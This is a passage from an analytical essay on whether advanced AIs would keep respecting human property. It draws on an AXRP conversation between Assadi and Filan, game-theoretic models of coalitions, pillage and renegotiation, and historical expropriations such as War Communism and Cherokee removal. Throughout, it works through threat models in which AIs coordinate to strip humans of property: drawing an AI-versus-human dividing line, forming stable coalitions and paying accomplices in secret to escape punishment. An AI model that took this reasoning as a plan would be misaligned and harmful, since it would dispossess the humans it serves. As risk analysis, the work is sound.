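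The chain can survive even if everyone is sure that a last generation will come, as long as no one knows when. Suppose each generation learns that it is the last only when it arrives. A strong generation then obeys the rule if its successor has at least a two-thirds chance of being replaced in turn, because 0.9 × 2/3 × 10 = 6. Humans would be safe until the last generation appeared or became predictable.

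But foresight strengthens restraint if every generation really will be replaced. Without foresight, a proud generation might think it had an even chance of never being replaced. It would then expect its savings to be at risk only half the time, so future protection would be worth only 4.5 today, and it would take the 6. If it could foresee its replacement, it would leave its elders alone.

Assadi doubts that obsolescence will ever end. He says tastes will keep changing even after physics and engineering are finished, so the AIs that are best at making one year's fashionable rubber bracelets may not be best at making the next year's. This would put some AIs out of work, but the argument works only if they also become weak, because an unemployed AI that can still defend its savings doesn't need a rule that protects the defenceless.

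AIs might also avoid obsolescence by upgrading themselves. Assadi asks why humans could not do the same, and Filan answers that designers can make AIs easy to upgrade, whereas evolution did not make brains that way. Both may be right for a while, but if AIs can keep up forever and humans cannot, the AIs are effectively all members of the last generation.

An AI might even welcome its successors. In the supplement to If Anyone Builds It, Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that several AIs might together build one new AI to pursue a combination of their goals. An AI that cared only about those goals would lose little if such a successor took its property, since the successor would use it for much the same ends.

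A generation known to be the last might still respect property rights if the habit of respecting them had changed what it wanted. Milchtaich and Weiss (2002), in *Acquired Cooperation in Finite-Horizon Games*, study players who find defecting less attractive the longer they cooperate. Such players may cooperate even near a known end, which can make cooperation possible from the beginning. This is somewhat reassuring for humans if AIs acquire habits this way, but the AIs would then be restrained by their changed motives rather than by the fear of being next.

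### A strike by lesser AIs

Assadi's fallback argument is that AIs that know they will never be obsolete may still depend on lesser AIs that have something to fear. In the example he and Filan discuss on AXRP, the best AIs do 60% of the work, lesser ones do 40% and humans do none. If the best AIs rob the humans, the lesser AIs may go on strike or refuse to work for the same wages.

Even a small threat can deter the best AIs from robbing humans. Suppose the lesser AIs earn 40 per period and would ask for a tenth more after a robbery to make up for the danger of being next. At a discount factor of 0.9, paying an extra 4 in every later period costs the equivalent of 36 today, so the best AIs would not rob humans for less than that.

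Filan objected that the best AIs could kill the lesser ones and run copies of themselves on the same computers. A human conqueror cannot do that, which makes conquest more tempting for an AI. Assadi answered that computers are easier to wreck than land, so AIs facing robbery could destroy the machines they run on and leave nothing to steal. Filan thought owners would protect valuable computers better, and they left the question open. Assadi also pointed out that simple, repetitive work suits small models that need little computing power, so whoever destroyed the current ones would soon have to build more.

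Complete foresight weakens the strike in a way the paper does not discuss. The lesser AIs would already know when the best ones will stop needing them. If they are going to lose everything on that day regardless, they learn nothing new from seeing humans robbed. They would already have asked for higher wages, so the robbery gives them no reason to ask for more.

The strike works better as another chain, in which each generation of lesser AIs refuses to work for anyone who robs its retired predecessors, because it will need its successors to do the same for it. This chain can continue under a ruler that never becomes obsolete, provided the ruler always needs some new kind of worker. It would protect humans only if the lesser AIs counted us among the retired.

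### Where the taking could stop

So far the AIs' rule has covered both humans and AIs. Suppose the rule is instead to leave alone any *AI* that left other AIs alone when it was strong. The first generation can then rob humans, keep what it takes, and still be safe in old age. Later generations are as secure as before, because each would gain 6 by robbing its elders but lose its own savings, which are worth 9 to it. The fear of being next can therefore stop AIs from robbing each other without protecting humans.

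This second rule relies on a *dividing line*, a visible difference that lets agents agree whose property is protected. An AI about to rob someone has to consider how likely it is to end up on the unprotected side itself. If the line is based on ability, so that only AIs above some level of skill are safe, each AI has to worry that later ones will raise the level. A line between AIs and humans carries no such risk, because an AI never becomes human.

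Robbing humans can benefit an AI even if it isn't certain that the line will hold. The AI in the earlier table with ten periods of strength left gains from robbing them as long as it is at least 86% sure. A clear line also makes robbery easier to organise, since anyone who attacks across it can expect others on the same side to join in or do nothing to stop it.

Yudkowsky and Soares expect AIs to draw such a line. In the supplement to *If Anyone Builds It*, they compare human owners to mice that legally own most of a city and make all its big decisions. Nobody can say when the city's people would take over, but few would expect the arrangement to last. In *on owning galaxies*, Lermen accepts that AIs might develop mutual recognition, much as countries have international law, but says humans would not be parties to it. He adds that a superhuman AI could in any case get people to sign away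 all their property without breaking the law.

Assadi considers three rules that could replace the present one. Under the first, a single superintelligence would own everything. He accepts that nothing in his argument would prevent this, since the superintelligence would have no other agents to worry about. He puts the chance of a runaway software explosion at 5 to 10%. Under the second rule, only agents with superhuman skill at coordinating could own property, and under the third, only AIs could.

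Assadi argued against the rule based on coordination with an example from Katja Grace. Ants could clean the insides of pipes for us, but we don't hire them, mainly because we can't explain the offer to them. AIs, by contrast, will be able to talk to humans. Filan suspected that AIs might have an even better way of dealing with each other that humans could never learn. Assadi replied that a man selling ice cream on a beach doesn't understand Amazon's corporate structure, and Amazon leaves him alone. But the police and the courts protect the ice cream seller, and his freezer is worth very little to Amazon. A better reply, which they also discussed, is that AIs with one new form of coordination would have to fear later AIs with another.

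That reply does not work against a rule that protects all AIs and no humans. Here Assadi relies on change being gradual. AIs are far ahead of people at some tasks and behind at others, so he expects a long period of AIs and people working together in mixed organisations. Different kinds of AI will have different abilities and allies, and he sees no reason why the natural division should be between AIs and humans. He thinks denying AIs rights would create that division. Slave revolts have often led to indiscriminate killing of free people, as in Haiti, where Jean-Jacques Dessalines ordered the killing of the French in 1804.

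Dessalines's order also shows how precisely an angry coalition can choose its victims. He spared most of the Poles, many of whom had deserted the French army, and the constitution of 1805 made them Haitian citizens. Conduct can therefore affect who is spared, which supports Assadi's hope that treating AIs well now would help. The order also suggests that robbers do not need a simple difference in appearance to pick their victims. If humans and AIs own shares in the same companies, a robber would need the share register to tell them apart, and AIs with excellent information would presumably have it. Mixed ownership would protect us more if many owners were hard to classify as human or AI, such as digital copies of human brains or people with artificial parts.

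Filan offered an awkward test of the idea. If the idea holds, humans who expect superhuman AI ought to treat pigs well, in case AIs follow our example, yet most people who work on AI risk still eat meat. Assadi replied that most of humanity has never considered the matter, while AIs will always know that newer AIs are coming. He also said that animals do not take part in any rule against killing. AIs could turn this second reply against us by saying that humans did not respect AI property when they had the chance.

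### Robberies that spread and robberies that did not

Filan also worried that if each AI has even a 0.5% chance of robbing humans, one may eventually do it, and the rest will then have less reason to hold back. At that rate, the chance of at least one robbery is 39% with a hundred independent AIs and 92% with five hundred. Assadi agreed that this was somewhat concerning and hoped that AIs would police each other. Historically, robbery has sometimes spread from one group to the next and sometimes stayed confined to certain groups for generations.

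Assadi's main example of what expropriation does to an economy is War Communism, the policy under which the Bolsheviks seized Russian industry and requisitioned grain between 1918 and 1921. He says industrial output fell by 80% and the grain harvest by 40%. *Russia's Home Front, 1914-1922* (Harrison and Markevich, 2012) gives broadly similar figures. The table shows output on Soviet territory as a percentage of its 1913 level.

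| Year | Large-scale industry | Agriculture | National income per head |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1917 | 73 | 80 | 77 |
| 1918 | 31 | 61 | 47 |
| 1919 | 17 | 53 | 41 |
| 1920 | 17 | 50 | 41 |
| 1921 | 16 | 45 | 37 |

Russia was also fighting a civil war, so the seizures cannot explain the whole fall in output. But output fell fastest before the heaviest fighting, and the decline was concentrated in the industries that the state took over early. From 1917 to 1919, peasants reduced the area they sowed by a fifth in provinces with fighting and by 12% in provinces without it. Harrison and Markevich conclude that confiscation and rule by decree were probably the first cause of the disruption, though they say there is still no definitive study of the subject.

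The order of the Bolsheviks' seizures closely fits the fear of being next. They began with aristocratic estates and church property. Peasant communities took much of that land, and the new government gained some loyalty in return. By the summer of 1918 it was requisitioning grain, so a peasant who took a landlord's field in 1917 could have lost his own harvest a year later. At first the government accused only the richer peasants of hoarding, then it made whole villages and regions responsible for deliveries. By November 1920 state ownership extended to workshops with one or two workers.

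Russian output collapsed because the state was robbing the people who produced it. Peasants who expected to lose their surplus stopped growing one. If AIs robbed humans who did no work, output would not collapse unless the AIs expected to be robbed too.

In the United States, slavery existed alongside secure property for white people for about two centuries. White people were unusually safe from being enslaved themselves. Under a Virginia law of 1662, a child was free or enslaved according to the status of its mother, so a white planter had no reason to fear that he or his children would be next. By 1860 nearly four million people were enslaved, and white Americans were still investing in land, railways and factories. Slaveholders did fear revolt. After Nat Turner's rebellion of 1831, the Virginia legislature debated whether slavery was too dangerous to keep, but did not abolish it. AIs much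 stronger than humans would have less reason to fear a revolt by their victims.

Something similar seems to have continued after abolition. In *Violence and Economic Activity* (2014), the economist Lisa Cook compared patents by Black inventors from 1870 to 1940 with lynchings, segregation laws and riots, including some in which white mobs destroyed Black homes and businesses. She estimated that violence prevented more than 1,100 patents by Black inventors, who obtained only 726 in the whole period. Where the rule of law broke down, patenting by white inventors declined too, but only the decline among Black inventors was statistically significant. With so few patents, this is weak evidence that the two groups differed, but it is what one would expect if white inventors trusted the color line to protect them.

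A regime can also start targeting people it had spared. Assadi recalls Martin Niemöller, the Lutheran pastor who at first supported Hitler and later wrote the famous lines about those for whom he had not spoken out. Niemöller turned against the regime when it began to target Christians of Jewish descent, including members of his own congregation. He had been wrong about where the persecution would stop. However, most Germans who were neither Jewish nor politically suspect kept their property, and many acquired property that had belonged to Jews.

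Assadi argues that total expropriation is rare even in conquest. The Aztec royal family joined the Spanish nobility, and some Indian princes kept their lands throughout British rule. The Mongols, he says, planned to kill the northern Chinese and turn their fields into pasture, until the adviser Yelü Chucai persuaded them to collect taxes instead. These rulers had practical reasons for restraint, since local princes helped them govern and farmers paid tax. Owners who can do neither can take little reassurance from these examples.

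Assadi thinks the colonisation of Tasmania is the closest case to what many people fear from AI. European settlers killed many Aboriginal Tasmanians and took the whole island. He attributes this to the enormous gap in technology, the lack of any shared system of property, and the absence of an authority with which the settlers could have negotiated. The last reason is doubtful, because the colonial government did negotiate, and used the talks to complete the removal. In the early 1830s its agent, George Augustus Robinson, travelled around the island and persuaded most of the survivors to move to Flinders Island, where many of them soon died.

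The Cherokee had much more in common with the people who robbed them. Thomas Jefferson's policy, as Assadi describes it, was to encourage them to take up modern farming so that they would need less land and could give up the rest in a partly forced sale. Many did, and in 1827 they adopted a written constitution modelled on that of the United States. Georgia nevertheless distributed their land to white settlers by lottery, and federal troops marched most of the remaining Cherokee west in 1838. Assadi thinks this was a mistake even in selfish terms, because other tribes learned not to trust American promises and fought harder. But those tribes were Native Americans too. The white Georgians who won land in the lottery had no reason to think that anyone would take it from them next. Human owners could likewise share a legal system with AIs for decades and still find that the AIs distinguished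 between humans and AIs.

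## When the strong can act together

White Georgians could take Cherokee land partly because enough of them acted together. Likely victims can also protect their property by acting together. In *The Political Foundations of Democracy and the Rule of the Law*, Weingast (1997) argues that rulers respect citizens' rights only when doing so is in the rulers' own interest, which depends on whether citizens can agree on when to resist.

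Suppose a ruler can take 3 each season from either of two villages. Resistance works only if both villages resist, and each loses 1 by resisting. If the ruler robs the eastern village, the western one has to give up 1 to save the eastern village's harvest. It will do so if the eastern village would otherwise refuse to help it later, because a ruler who then robbed it every second season would take more than 12 from it in today's terms, at a discount factor of 0.9. A ruler who expects both villages to resist any theft leaves them alone, so neither has to resist.

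The villages must also agree on what counts as theft, since the ruler will probably call it a tax or a fine. *Microfoundations of the Rule of Law* (Hadfield and Weingast, 2014) argues that ordinary people can punish together only if they share a standard of what deserves punishment. Hadfield and Weingast think an institution can supply such a standard if its rules are, among other things, stable, open, universal and clear. England's Glorious Revolution, one of Weingast's cases, produced one. Charles II had attacked the Whig party with the help of the Tories, and James II then turned on the Tories too. Both parties backed William of Orange in 1688, and the Declaration of Rights of 1689 listed things that no king could do again.

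But the ruler could also offer the western village 2 out of every 3 taken from the eastern one. If the western village is confident that the ruler will never turn on it, it gains from every theft and has no reason to resist. A rule against theft therefore has to protect the people who enforce it, but it can leave out anyone whose help they don't need.

A ruler may even want supporters to be able to act together. *Autocrat's Credibility Problem and Foundations of the Constitutional State* (2008) starts with supporters who have trouble trusting a new leader, because the leader could gain by cheating them after winning. If they meet in a council where all of them would learn that the leader had cheated one of them, the leader would risk losing everyone's support, which makes the leader's promises believable. But the council protects only its members, and the leader may have promised them other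 people's land.

### Coalitions that can win and last

In *Coalition Formation in Political Games*, Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin (2006) work out which groups of strong agents would hold together. Each agent has a fixed amount of power, and a group's power is the sum of its members' power. Under majority rule, a group with more than half of all the power can permanently remove everyone else. The survivors may then remove more agents, and those left at the end divide a fixed amount of resources in proportion to their power. No agent can make a binding promise about what it will do after a removal.

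A group can take control and keep it, as the *ruling coalition*, only if it meets two conditions:

- It has more than half of all the power.
- It contains no smaller group that could remove the other members and then hold together itself.

Two agents with powers 3 and 4 cannot share control, because the stronger one has more than half of their combined power and will remove the weaker. The same is true of any two agents whose powers are not exactly equal.

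Three agents with powers 3, 4 and 5 can share control. Any two of them are strong enough to remove the third, but the stronger of the two would then remove the weaker. The weaker one foresees this and refuses to take part, so all three stay. This works because each agent can see two moves ahead, and it doesn't require any of them to be uncertain about anything.

Acemoglu, Egorov and Sonin recall in a later article that Gordon Tullock, who wrote *The Calculus of Consent* with Buchanan, expected a military junta to shrink over time to "just one man". Their model suggests that the shrinking can stop at three. Roman history fits this quite well. Caesar, Pompey and Crassus dominated Rome together until Crassus died in 53 BC, and by 49 BC Caesar and Pompey were at war. Octavian and Antony likewise fought each other after Octavian pushed aside Lepidus, the third member of their alliance. Two cases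 prove little, and both wars had other causes.

If a weak agent with a power of 0.1 joins the three with powers of 3, 4 and 5, the three can remove it and return to their earlier position, where none of them dares to remove another. Robbing the weak agent therefore doesn't put any of the three at risk. The argument that the strong will spare the weak for fear of being next fails here, because it requires that there be no point at which the removals can safely stop.

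The table shows who remains in this and some other cases. The last two come from Acemoglu and colleagues.

| Powers | Who remains | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| 3, 4 | 4 | It has more than half of the power |
| 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | The weaker member of any pair would be next |
| 0.1, 3, 4, 5 | 3, 4, 5 | They can remove the weak agent and stop |
| 2, 3, 4, 5 | 2, 3, 4 | They can remove the strongest agent and stop |
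| 3, 4, 5, 10 | 3, 4, 5 | The agent with 10 would dominate any smaller group it joined |
| 2, 4, 7, 10 | 4, 7, 10 | In every other group of three, one agent has more than half |

Being strong is not always an advantage. In the fourth row, the agents with 3, 4 and 5 could also remove the agent with 2 and stop there. But the agents with 3 and 4 get larger shares if they keep the agent with 2 as a partner instead of the agent with 5. The agent with 3, for example, gets a third of the resources instead of a quarter.

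Acemoglu and colleagues note that an agent might want to "give up their guns" so that others will accept it. In the fifth row, the agent with 10 would have to reduce its power to below 5. The agents with 3 and 4 would then prefer it as a partner to the agent with 5, who would be removed instead. The agent that started with 10 would also have to be unable to rearm, since nobody in the model can make a binding promise.

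When many agents have nearly equal power, only groups of 1, 3, 7, 15 and so on hold together, where each size is twice the previous one plus one. Ten nearly equal AIs would therefore remove three members and stop at seven, and a hundred would stop at 63. So strong agents may have good reason to fear being removed at first, but once their group reaches one of these sizes, they can rob outsiders without reviving that fear.

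An agent with more than half of all the power rules alone. If the others can see that one of them will soon reach that point, they may try to remove it first, but they need to be able to hold together afterwards. Agents with power 3, 4 and 5 could safely remove a rival with 10 that was about to grow to 13. If those three are the only agents and the one with 5 is about to grow to 8, the agent with 3 has nothing to gain by helping to stop it, because the agent with 4 would remove the agent with 3 immediately afterwards. The agent with 3 does better to keep its share while it can.

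### A weak agent as a counterweight

Strong agents may find a weak agent useful if it can tip the balance between them. Suppose two strong agents have power 3 and 4. A third agent is then safe only if its power exceeds 1. If its power is less than 1, the agent with 4 has more than half of the total power and removes both of the others. If its power is more than 1, the two strong agents need it to keep the peace between them, and they give it a share of the resources in proportion to its power.

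The agent with 3 therefore has a selfish reason to protect a weak neighbour, and even to arm it. *Pillage games with multiple stable sets* (MacKenzie, Kerber and Rowat, 2015) gives two real examples of strong parties strengthening weaker ones. Great powers send military aid to their clients, and Google sold patents to the phone maker HTC, which used them days later to bring a case against Apple.

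Strong agents may keep a weak one if they foresee needing it later as a counterweight. Suppose the weak agent has a power of 0.7 and the strong ones again have 3, 4 and 5. If these powers are not going to change, the three strong agents remove the weak one. Now suppose everyone knows that the agent with 3 will soon fall to 0.5. Without the weak agent, the agent with 5 will then have more than half of the total power and rule alone. With the weak agent, the agent with 5 will have slightly less than half, 5 out of 10.2, and all four can stay together. The agents with 3 and 4 will therefore refuse to remove the weak agent now.

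But the weak agent may be safer if nobody knows whether the fall will come. Suppose the chance is 30%, and the agents have to decide once and for all whether to keep the weak agent. The agent with 4 can expect 34% of the resources if they keep it and 23% if they remove it. The agent with 3 can expect 18% and 17.5%. Both vote to keep the weak agent, and they have the power to insist. If everyone can foresee whether the fall will come, they keep the weak agent only in the 30% of cases where they will need it.

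A power of 0.1 would not be enough in this example, because the agent with 5 would still have more than half. Human owners could be a useful counterweight only if they had some power of their own and the strong agents were evenly matched.

### When wealth is power

Acemoglu and colleagues keep each agent's power fixed, so robbing someone makes the robbers richer but no stronger. In *Pillage and property*, Jordan (2006) studies games in which power can depend on wealth as well as on numbers. Any group can take the wealth of any weaker group, at no cost and with no risk of failure. Jordan offers this as a model of Hobbes's anarchy, although Hobbes thought even the strong could lose. In Jordan's main example, a group's power is its total wealth.

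A group can impose a new division of wealth if those who gain from it have more power together than those who lose. Anyone whose wealth stays the same counts on neither side.

Suppose A owns half of everything, while B and C own a quarter each. A can rob C, because B loses nothing and stays out of it. A then has three-quarters and can rob B as well. If B foresees this, it will defend C. Together B and C own half, as much as A, so A isn't strong enough to rob either of them.

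A small change in the shares removes the protection. If A has 50, B has 30 and C has 20, then B can rob C and reach 50. A has no reason to intervene, because B will then be only as strong as A and unable to rob it. An equal three-way division also fails, because two of the owners can rob the third and end up with half each, and neither has to fear the other. The bystander's fear therefore protects C only if the robbery would make the robber strong enough to rob the bystander next.

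Jordan uses a concept from von Neumann and Morgenstern, the *stable set*, to describe which divisions can last. It is a set of divisions that meets two conditions:

- No group can impose a change from one division in the set to another.
- From any division outside the set, some group can impose a change to a division in the set.

With three owners and power equal to wealth, the stable set contains every division in which one owner has everything, two have half each, or one has half and the others a quarter each. If A, B and C hold 50, 25 and 25 percent and A robs C, the shares become 75, 25 and 0, which is outside the set. A would then take B's share too, so B would also lose in the end. Jordan proves that if everyone shares the same expectations about where each robbery will lead, and judges it by the final result, the divisions in the stable set are the ones that no group can profitably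 disturb.

Property can therefore last among owners who foresee each other's robberies, but only if it is divided in one of a few exact ways. If a shock moves one unit from B to A in the first example, A has 51 and takes everything. Foreseeing the shock would help B and C only if they could correct for it in advance.

If numbers matter more than wealth, the third owner does even worse. In *Stable sets in majority pillage games*, Jordan and Obadia assume that the larger group wins and that wealth only breaks ties. The robbers need to outnumber only their victims, so bystanders again don't count. With three owners, every division in the stable set gives two of them half each and the third nothing.

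A dominant agent leaves the others even less. In one game that MacKenzie and colleagues construct, an agent with a strength of 10 faces three weaker ones. It can take everything they have except at four particular divisions, where the three together exactly match its strength. The game has two stable sets. Both include the division in which the dominant agent owns everything, but the weaker agents' property is safe at a different pair of those four divisions in each. They built the game to disprove a conjecture that stable sets are always unique, so it is rather artificial. But it shows that agents could know everyone's power exactly and still not know which property was safe.

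### Seeing where a robbery leads

The bystander's decision depends on correctly predicting what the robber will do next. Dutta and Vohra (2016), in *Rational Expectations and Farsighted Stability*, argue that earlier theories of farsighted groups often got this wrong. In one example, two players start with 1 each. Player 1 can give this up and let player 2 choose between 10 for each of them and 20 for player 2 with nothing for player 1. An earlier theory predicts that player 1 will make the move, because it could lead to 10. But player 2 would choose the 20, so player 1 should stay put.

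In a rival theory, players assume the worst instead. Suppose that if player 1 moves, player 2 can then choose between two outcomes: 20 for player 2 and 10 for player 1, or 10 for player 2 and nothing for player 1. Player 1 stays put for fear of the second outcome, even though player 2 would be foolish to choose it. Dutta and Vohra require everyone to share one set of expectations, in which each group makes a move that is best for its members. A bystander then defends a victim only if robbing the bystander would be the robber's best next move. Under the stricter version of this requirement, their theory and that of Acemoglu and colleagues give the same answer about who remains.

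Dutta and Vohra also assume that what happens next depends only on the present situation, not on how the agents reached it. Dutta and Hannu Vartiainen later dropped this assumption. Without it, agents can treat a known robber differently from an honest owner with the same wealth and power, which they must do to punish robbery.

### Forgiving the thief

Agents who bargain well may find it hard to carry out a punishment that also hurts them. In the farming game, the farmer responds to a theft by planting only the corner from then on. Suppose the farmer gets 3 a season from trade and 1 from living off the corner. After a theft, both sides would prefer to resume trading, which would also raise the neighbour's gain from 1 to 4. If the neighbour expects to persuade the farmer to trade again, the threat does not deter it from stealing.

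Farrell and Maskin (1989), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games*, object that the standard theory of repeated dealings is inconsistent in assuming both that players can cooperate and that they will give up cooperation forever because one of them cheated once. They call an arrangement *weakly renegotiation-proof* if it never leads to a future that both players like less than another future the same arrangement allows. Permanent refusal to trade fails this test, because both players would rather go back to the start.

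Their main result is that an arrangement can last, if the players are patient enough, when each player can be punished in a way that leaves the offender with less than usual, even if it resists the punishment, and the other player with at least as much as usual. The other player then has no reason to forgive early.

In the farming game, compensation meets both conditions. After a theft, the farmer plants only the corner until the neighbour has paid 3, and then trade resumes. In the season when the neighbour pays, the farmer gets at least 4, more than the 3 it gets from trade, so it is willing to insist on payment. The neighbour gets −3 instead of 4. At a discount factor of 0.9, this loss of 7 next season is worth 6.3 today, slightly more than the 6 it gains by stealing. After a theft, the neighbour also does better by paying immediately. Paying now and trading afterwards is worth 33 to it,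 while taking the corner this season and paying in the next is worth 30.7.

The possibility of forgiveness doesn't have to destroy property between two patient agents. Evans and Maskin (1989), in *Efficient Renegotiation-Proof Equilibria in Repeated Games*, prove that almost every finite two-player game has an arrangement that wastes nothing and passes the weak test, if the players are patient enough. An arrangement passes a stricter test if the players would not abandon it for any other credible one, including one with quite different rules. Baliga and Evans (2000), in *Renegotiation in Repeated Games with Side-Payments*, show that patient players can find an arrangement that passes this test too if they have enough wealth to pay each other.

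The thief accepts the penalty here because it wants to trade with the victim again. A victim with nothing to offer would need others to punish the thief. Suppose three AIs trade with each other, and one of them robs a human who produces nothing the other two want. If the other two stop trading with the robber, all three AIs lose. They will therefore be tempted to resume trading, and they can do so while the robber keeps the property.

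The other two AIs could instead demand a payment for themselves, which they would be happy to collect. If they demanded more than the robber stood to take, there would be no robbery, and they would collect nothing. If they demanded less, they would get a share of the loot every time. Two AIs that coordinated well and cared only about their own gain would probably choose to demand less.

### Paying an accomplice in secret

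A group planning to break an arrangement can fail to act if one member fears the consequences more than the others. *Conventions and Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2019) studies groups that can act together today but cannot commit to what they will do later. If everyone can see what the others do, including any payments between them, patient players can still sustain every outcome that the folk theorem allows. They only have to deter one member of each possible group, so they can punish that member as a scapegoat and pardon the rest.

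For example, suppose two strong agents can seize property worth 10 by acting together, and the others can punish only one of them, with a loss of 8. The others could announce that they will punish whichever of the two took the smaller share. That agent would gain at most 5 and lose 8, so it would refuse to take part and the seizure wouldn't happen.

If the two can pay each other in secret, the others can't tell who took the smaller share and have to choose the scapegoat another way. Suppose they name one of the two in advance. The accomplice can secretly give the scapegoat 9 of the 10 they gained and keep 1. The scapegoat then loses 8, so both come out ahead by 1.

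*Coalitions in Repeated Games* (Ali and Liu, 2026), the newer version of the paper, includes an example of a firm that can buy all it needs from either of two suppliers. The goods are worth 10 a season and cost nothing to make. If they deal only once, the firm can play the suppliers against each other and keep the whole 10. If they deal repeatedly and the discount factor is two-thirds, the three can sustain a split of 4 for the firm and 3 for each supplier.

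The firm might try to cut out one supplier by making a private deal with the other. If the firm's share of that deal is at least 4, everyone goes back to the single-dealing outcome from the next season on. The supplier refuses such a deal because it would get at most 6 once and then nothing, which is worth an average of 2 a season. If the firm's share is less than 4, the others ignore the deal and the firm just loses money.

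This works only if the excluded supplier can see how the other two divided the money. If it can't, and the punishment for any private deal is a return to the single-dealing outcome, the firm can pay its partner the whole 10 in the first season. That is worth an average of 3.3 a season to the partner, more than the 3 it had. The firm gets nothing that season and 10 in every later one, an average of 6.7 instead of 4. Ali and Liu prove that no other punishment can solve the problem. With secret payments, the firm ends up with all the money, however patient everyone is.

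A group that can make secret payments can behave like a single agent with the combined strength of its members. Foreseeing every shock would not reveal these payments, because they are choices made by other agents rather than shocks. Agents who can inspect each other might still discover them.

Some groups don't even need payments. Ali and Liu find that a group whose members all want exactly the same thing cannot be split, because no punishment can hurt one of them without hurting the rest. Many copies of a single AI with one shared goal would be such a group. But if the members differ even very slightly in what they want, an arrangement among patient players can, in theory, divide them.

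Promises that a group of strong agents makes to the weak may also expire quickly. Miller and Watson (2025), in *Coalitions and Recurrent Negotiation in Multilateral Relational Contracts*, study insiders who regularly renegotiate the arrangement and outsiders who have no part in the talks. The insiders can promise the outsiders rewards, but these promises cannot last beyond the next renegotiation, because the outsiders will not be there to claim their share. If the insiders meet every period, they can reward outsiders only by paying them directly. A promise to respect an outsider's property for ever would then be worth very little, because it would have to survive every later meeting.

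### When robbery is not free

In the models of Acemoglu and Jordan, the robbers lose nothing in the attack, and total wealth stays the same. This makes robbery too attractive when there is little to take. Among agents with 0.1, 3, 4 and 5, the weak agent's share of the resources is only about 0.8%. If removing it would destroy more than that, through damage in the fighting or the loss of what it produces, the others would be better off leaving it alone.

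The same calculation is much less reassuring for owners who are weak but rich. Acemoglu and colleagues divide resources according to power, so their weak agents never own much. If an agent with almost no power owned 30% of everything, the strong would lose by removing it only if doing so destroyed at least that much. Human owners would be in roughly this position if AIs became powerful before becoming rich.

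Production also complicates Jordan's balance of power. *Power and efficiency in production pillage games* considers a land reform that would raise total output. The present owners could agree to give up their land in return for compensation, but the land, like the islands that Finland refused to give Stalin, is also a source of power, and without it they could not make anyone pay. They therefore block the reform, even though everyone could gain from it.

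Real agents are also unsure how strong the others are. The agents with 3, 4 and 5 can safely remove a weaker one only if they are confident that none of them is secretly stronger than the other two together. If the agent with 5 might really have 8, the other two have reason to look for more allies, including weak ones. Agents who knew everyone's power exactly could see which allies they needed and rob the rest.

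## Agents that can inspect and bind one another

Agents with powers of 3, 4 and 5 left each other alone in the last section because none of them could make a binding promise. With binding promises, the agents with 3 and 4 could agree never to turn on each other, then remove the agent with 5 and divide everything between themselves. The agent with 3 would get 43% of the resources instead of 25%, and the agent with 4 would get 57% instead of 33%. So binding promises can make robbery safe for the robbers, even when the victim is the strongest agent.

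Binding commitments can also protect the weak. When the farmer and the neighbour both knew that a flood would end the farm after season 50, property failed from the start. If the neighbour can bind itself to leave every crop alone, it gets 4 a season instead of the 1 it can take from the corner. The commitment works however impatient the neighbour is, because the neighbour gives up the option of stealing before there is anything to steal.

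Binding promises also solve the commitment problem that led a declining strong agent to attack. If the owner in that example could bind itself to hand over 0.64 of every yield for ever, the strong agent would get the same 6.4 it expected from fighting. The owner would keep 3.6, compared with the 1.6 it expected from a fight.

But that owner loses nearly two-thirds of its income, and the farmer may not do much better, since the neighbour could promise to leave the farmer only slightly more than the corner is worth. A strong agent that can bind itself will choose the promise that brings it the most, which may not be a promise to respect property.

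General rules of property are useful to agents who cannot agree separately on the use of each thing. Assadi accepts that AIs with no coordination problems would have no reason to keep property rights, because the rights exist to solve those problems. Two such AIs could write a contract setting out who may use each field, factory and power station, and each could check that the other will comply. The contract would not have to mention human owners.

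### Gauthier's constrained maximiser

The philosopher David Gauthier argued that some agents could keep bargains without an outside enforcer because of the kind of agent they are. *The Incompleat Egoist* (Gauthier, 1983) starts from a game in which two players each show heads or tails. Each wins $2 if both show heads and $1 if both show tails. If they differ, the one who shows tails wins $3 and the other loses $3. This is a prisoner's dilemma, so two players who care only about their own winnings get $1 each when they could have had $2.

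Hobbes's remedy is a sovereign who punishes anyone who breaks an agreement. This changes the payoffs so that keeping the agreement is the best choice, but the remedy has drawbacks that the players would rather avoid.

In *Morals by Agreement* (1986), Gauthier proposed changing the players instead. A *constrained maximiser* keeps fair bargains with those it expects to do the same, and pursues its own interest with everyone else. According to MacIntosh's summary in *Two Gauthiers?*, Gauthier argues that it is rational to acquire this disposition because agents who have it do better with each other than they could in any other way. A constrained maximiser keeps its word even after the other side has done its part, much as an updateless agent would. A neighbour with this disposition would leave the crop alone in season 50.

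The argument requires agents to recognise whether others are constrained. Suppose each constrained player judges this correctly with some fixed probability and shows heads when it thinks the other player is constrained, while everyone else always shows tails. The table shows how accurate the constrained players must be to earn more than the others in Gauthier's game.

| Share of players who are constrained | Accuracy needed |
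|---|---|
| 10% | 98% |
| 50% | 90% |
| 90% | 83% |

When constrained players are rare, they need to be almost perfect judges of character, because most of their mistakes let someone exploit them. Humans are rarely that good, but AIs might be if they could inspect each other directly.

Gauthier also says that nobody may bargain from a position they reached by making others worse off, so the neighbour could not seize the field and then bargain over its return. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Contractarianism*, this rule exists because people will not reliably keep an agreement that began with coercion. Agents that can bind each other do not have this worry, because if the farmer cannot break a promise to pay tribute, it does not matter to the neighbour that the farmer made it under threat.

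Gauthier's theory covers only those who can contribute to cooperation or threaten to disrupt it. He accepts that animals and people with the most severe disabilities from birth fall outside a morality based on mutual benefit. Some philosophers think this is enough to reject the theory, but it is harder to dismiss as a prediction about self-interested agents. A strong agent loses by sparing an owner who has nothing to offer, so the two have no shared gain to bargain over. Hume's defenceless creatures would therefore be no safer among constrained maximisers than they were before.

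### Programs that read each other

The computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz described a precise version of this idea in 2004. Each player submits a program to play on its behalf, and each program can read the other before choosing. A *program equilibrium* is a pair of programs such that neither player could do better by submitting a different one. Tennenholtz's program for a one-shot dilemma is very short:

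1. Read the other player's program.
2. If it is identical to this one, cooperate.
3. Otherwise, defect.

In Gauthier's game, where showing heads means cooperating, two players who both submit this program win $2 each. A player who submitted anything else would face tails and win at most $1, so neither has reason to switch. The game is played once, with no audience, and the players need not be patient.

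Mutual defection remains an equilibrium among programs of this kind, since a program that always defects is a best response to another that does the same. Tennenholtz found that such programs can sustain much the same range of outcomes in a single game as the folk theorem allows in repeated games. The farmer is therefore still guaranteed only the corner, and an owner who cannot hide or defend anything is guaranteed nothing.

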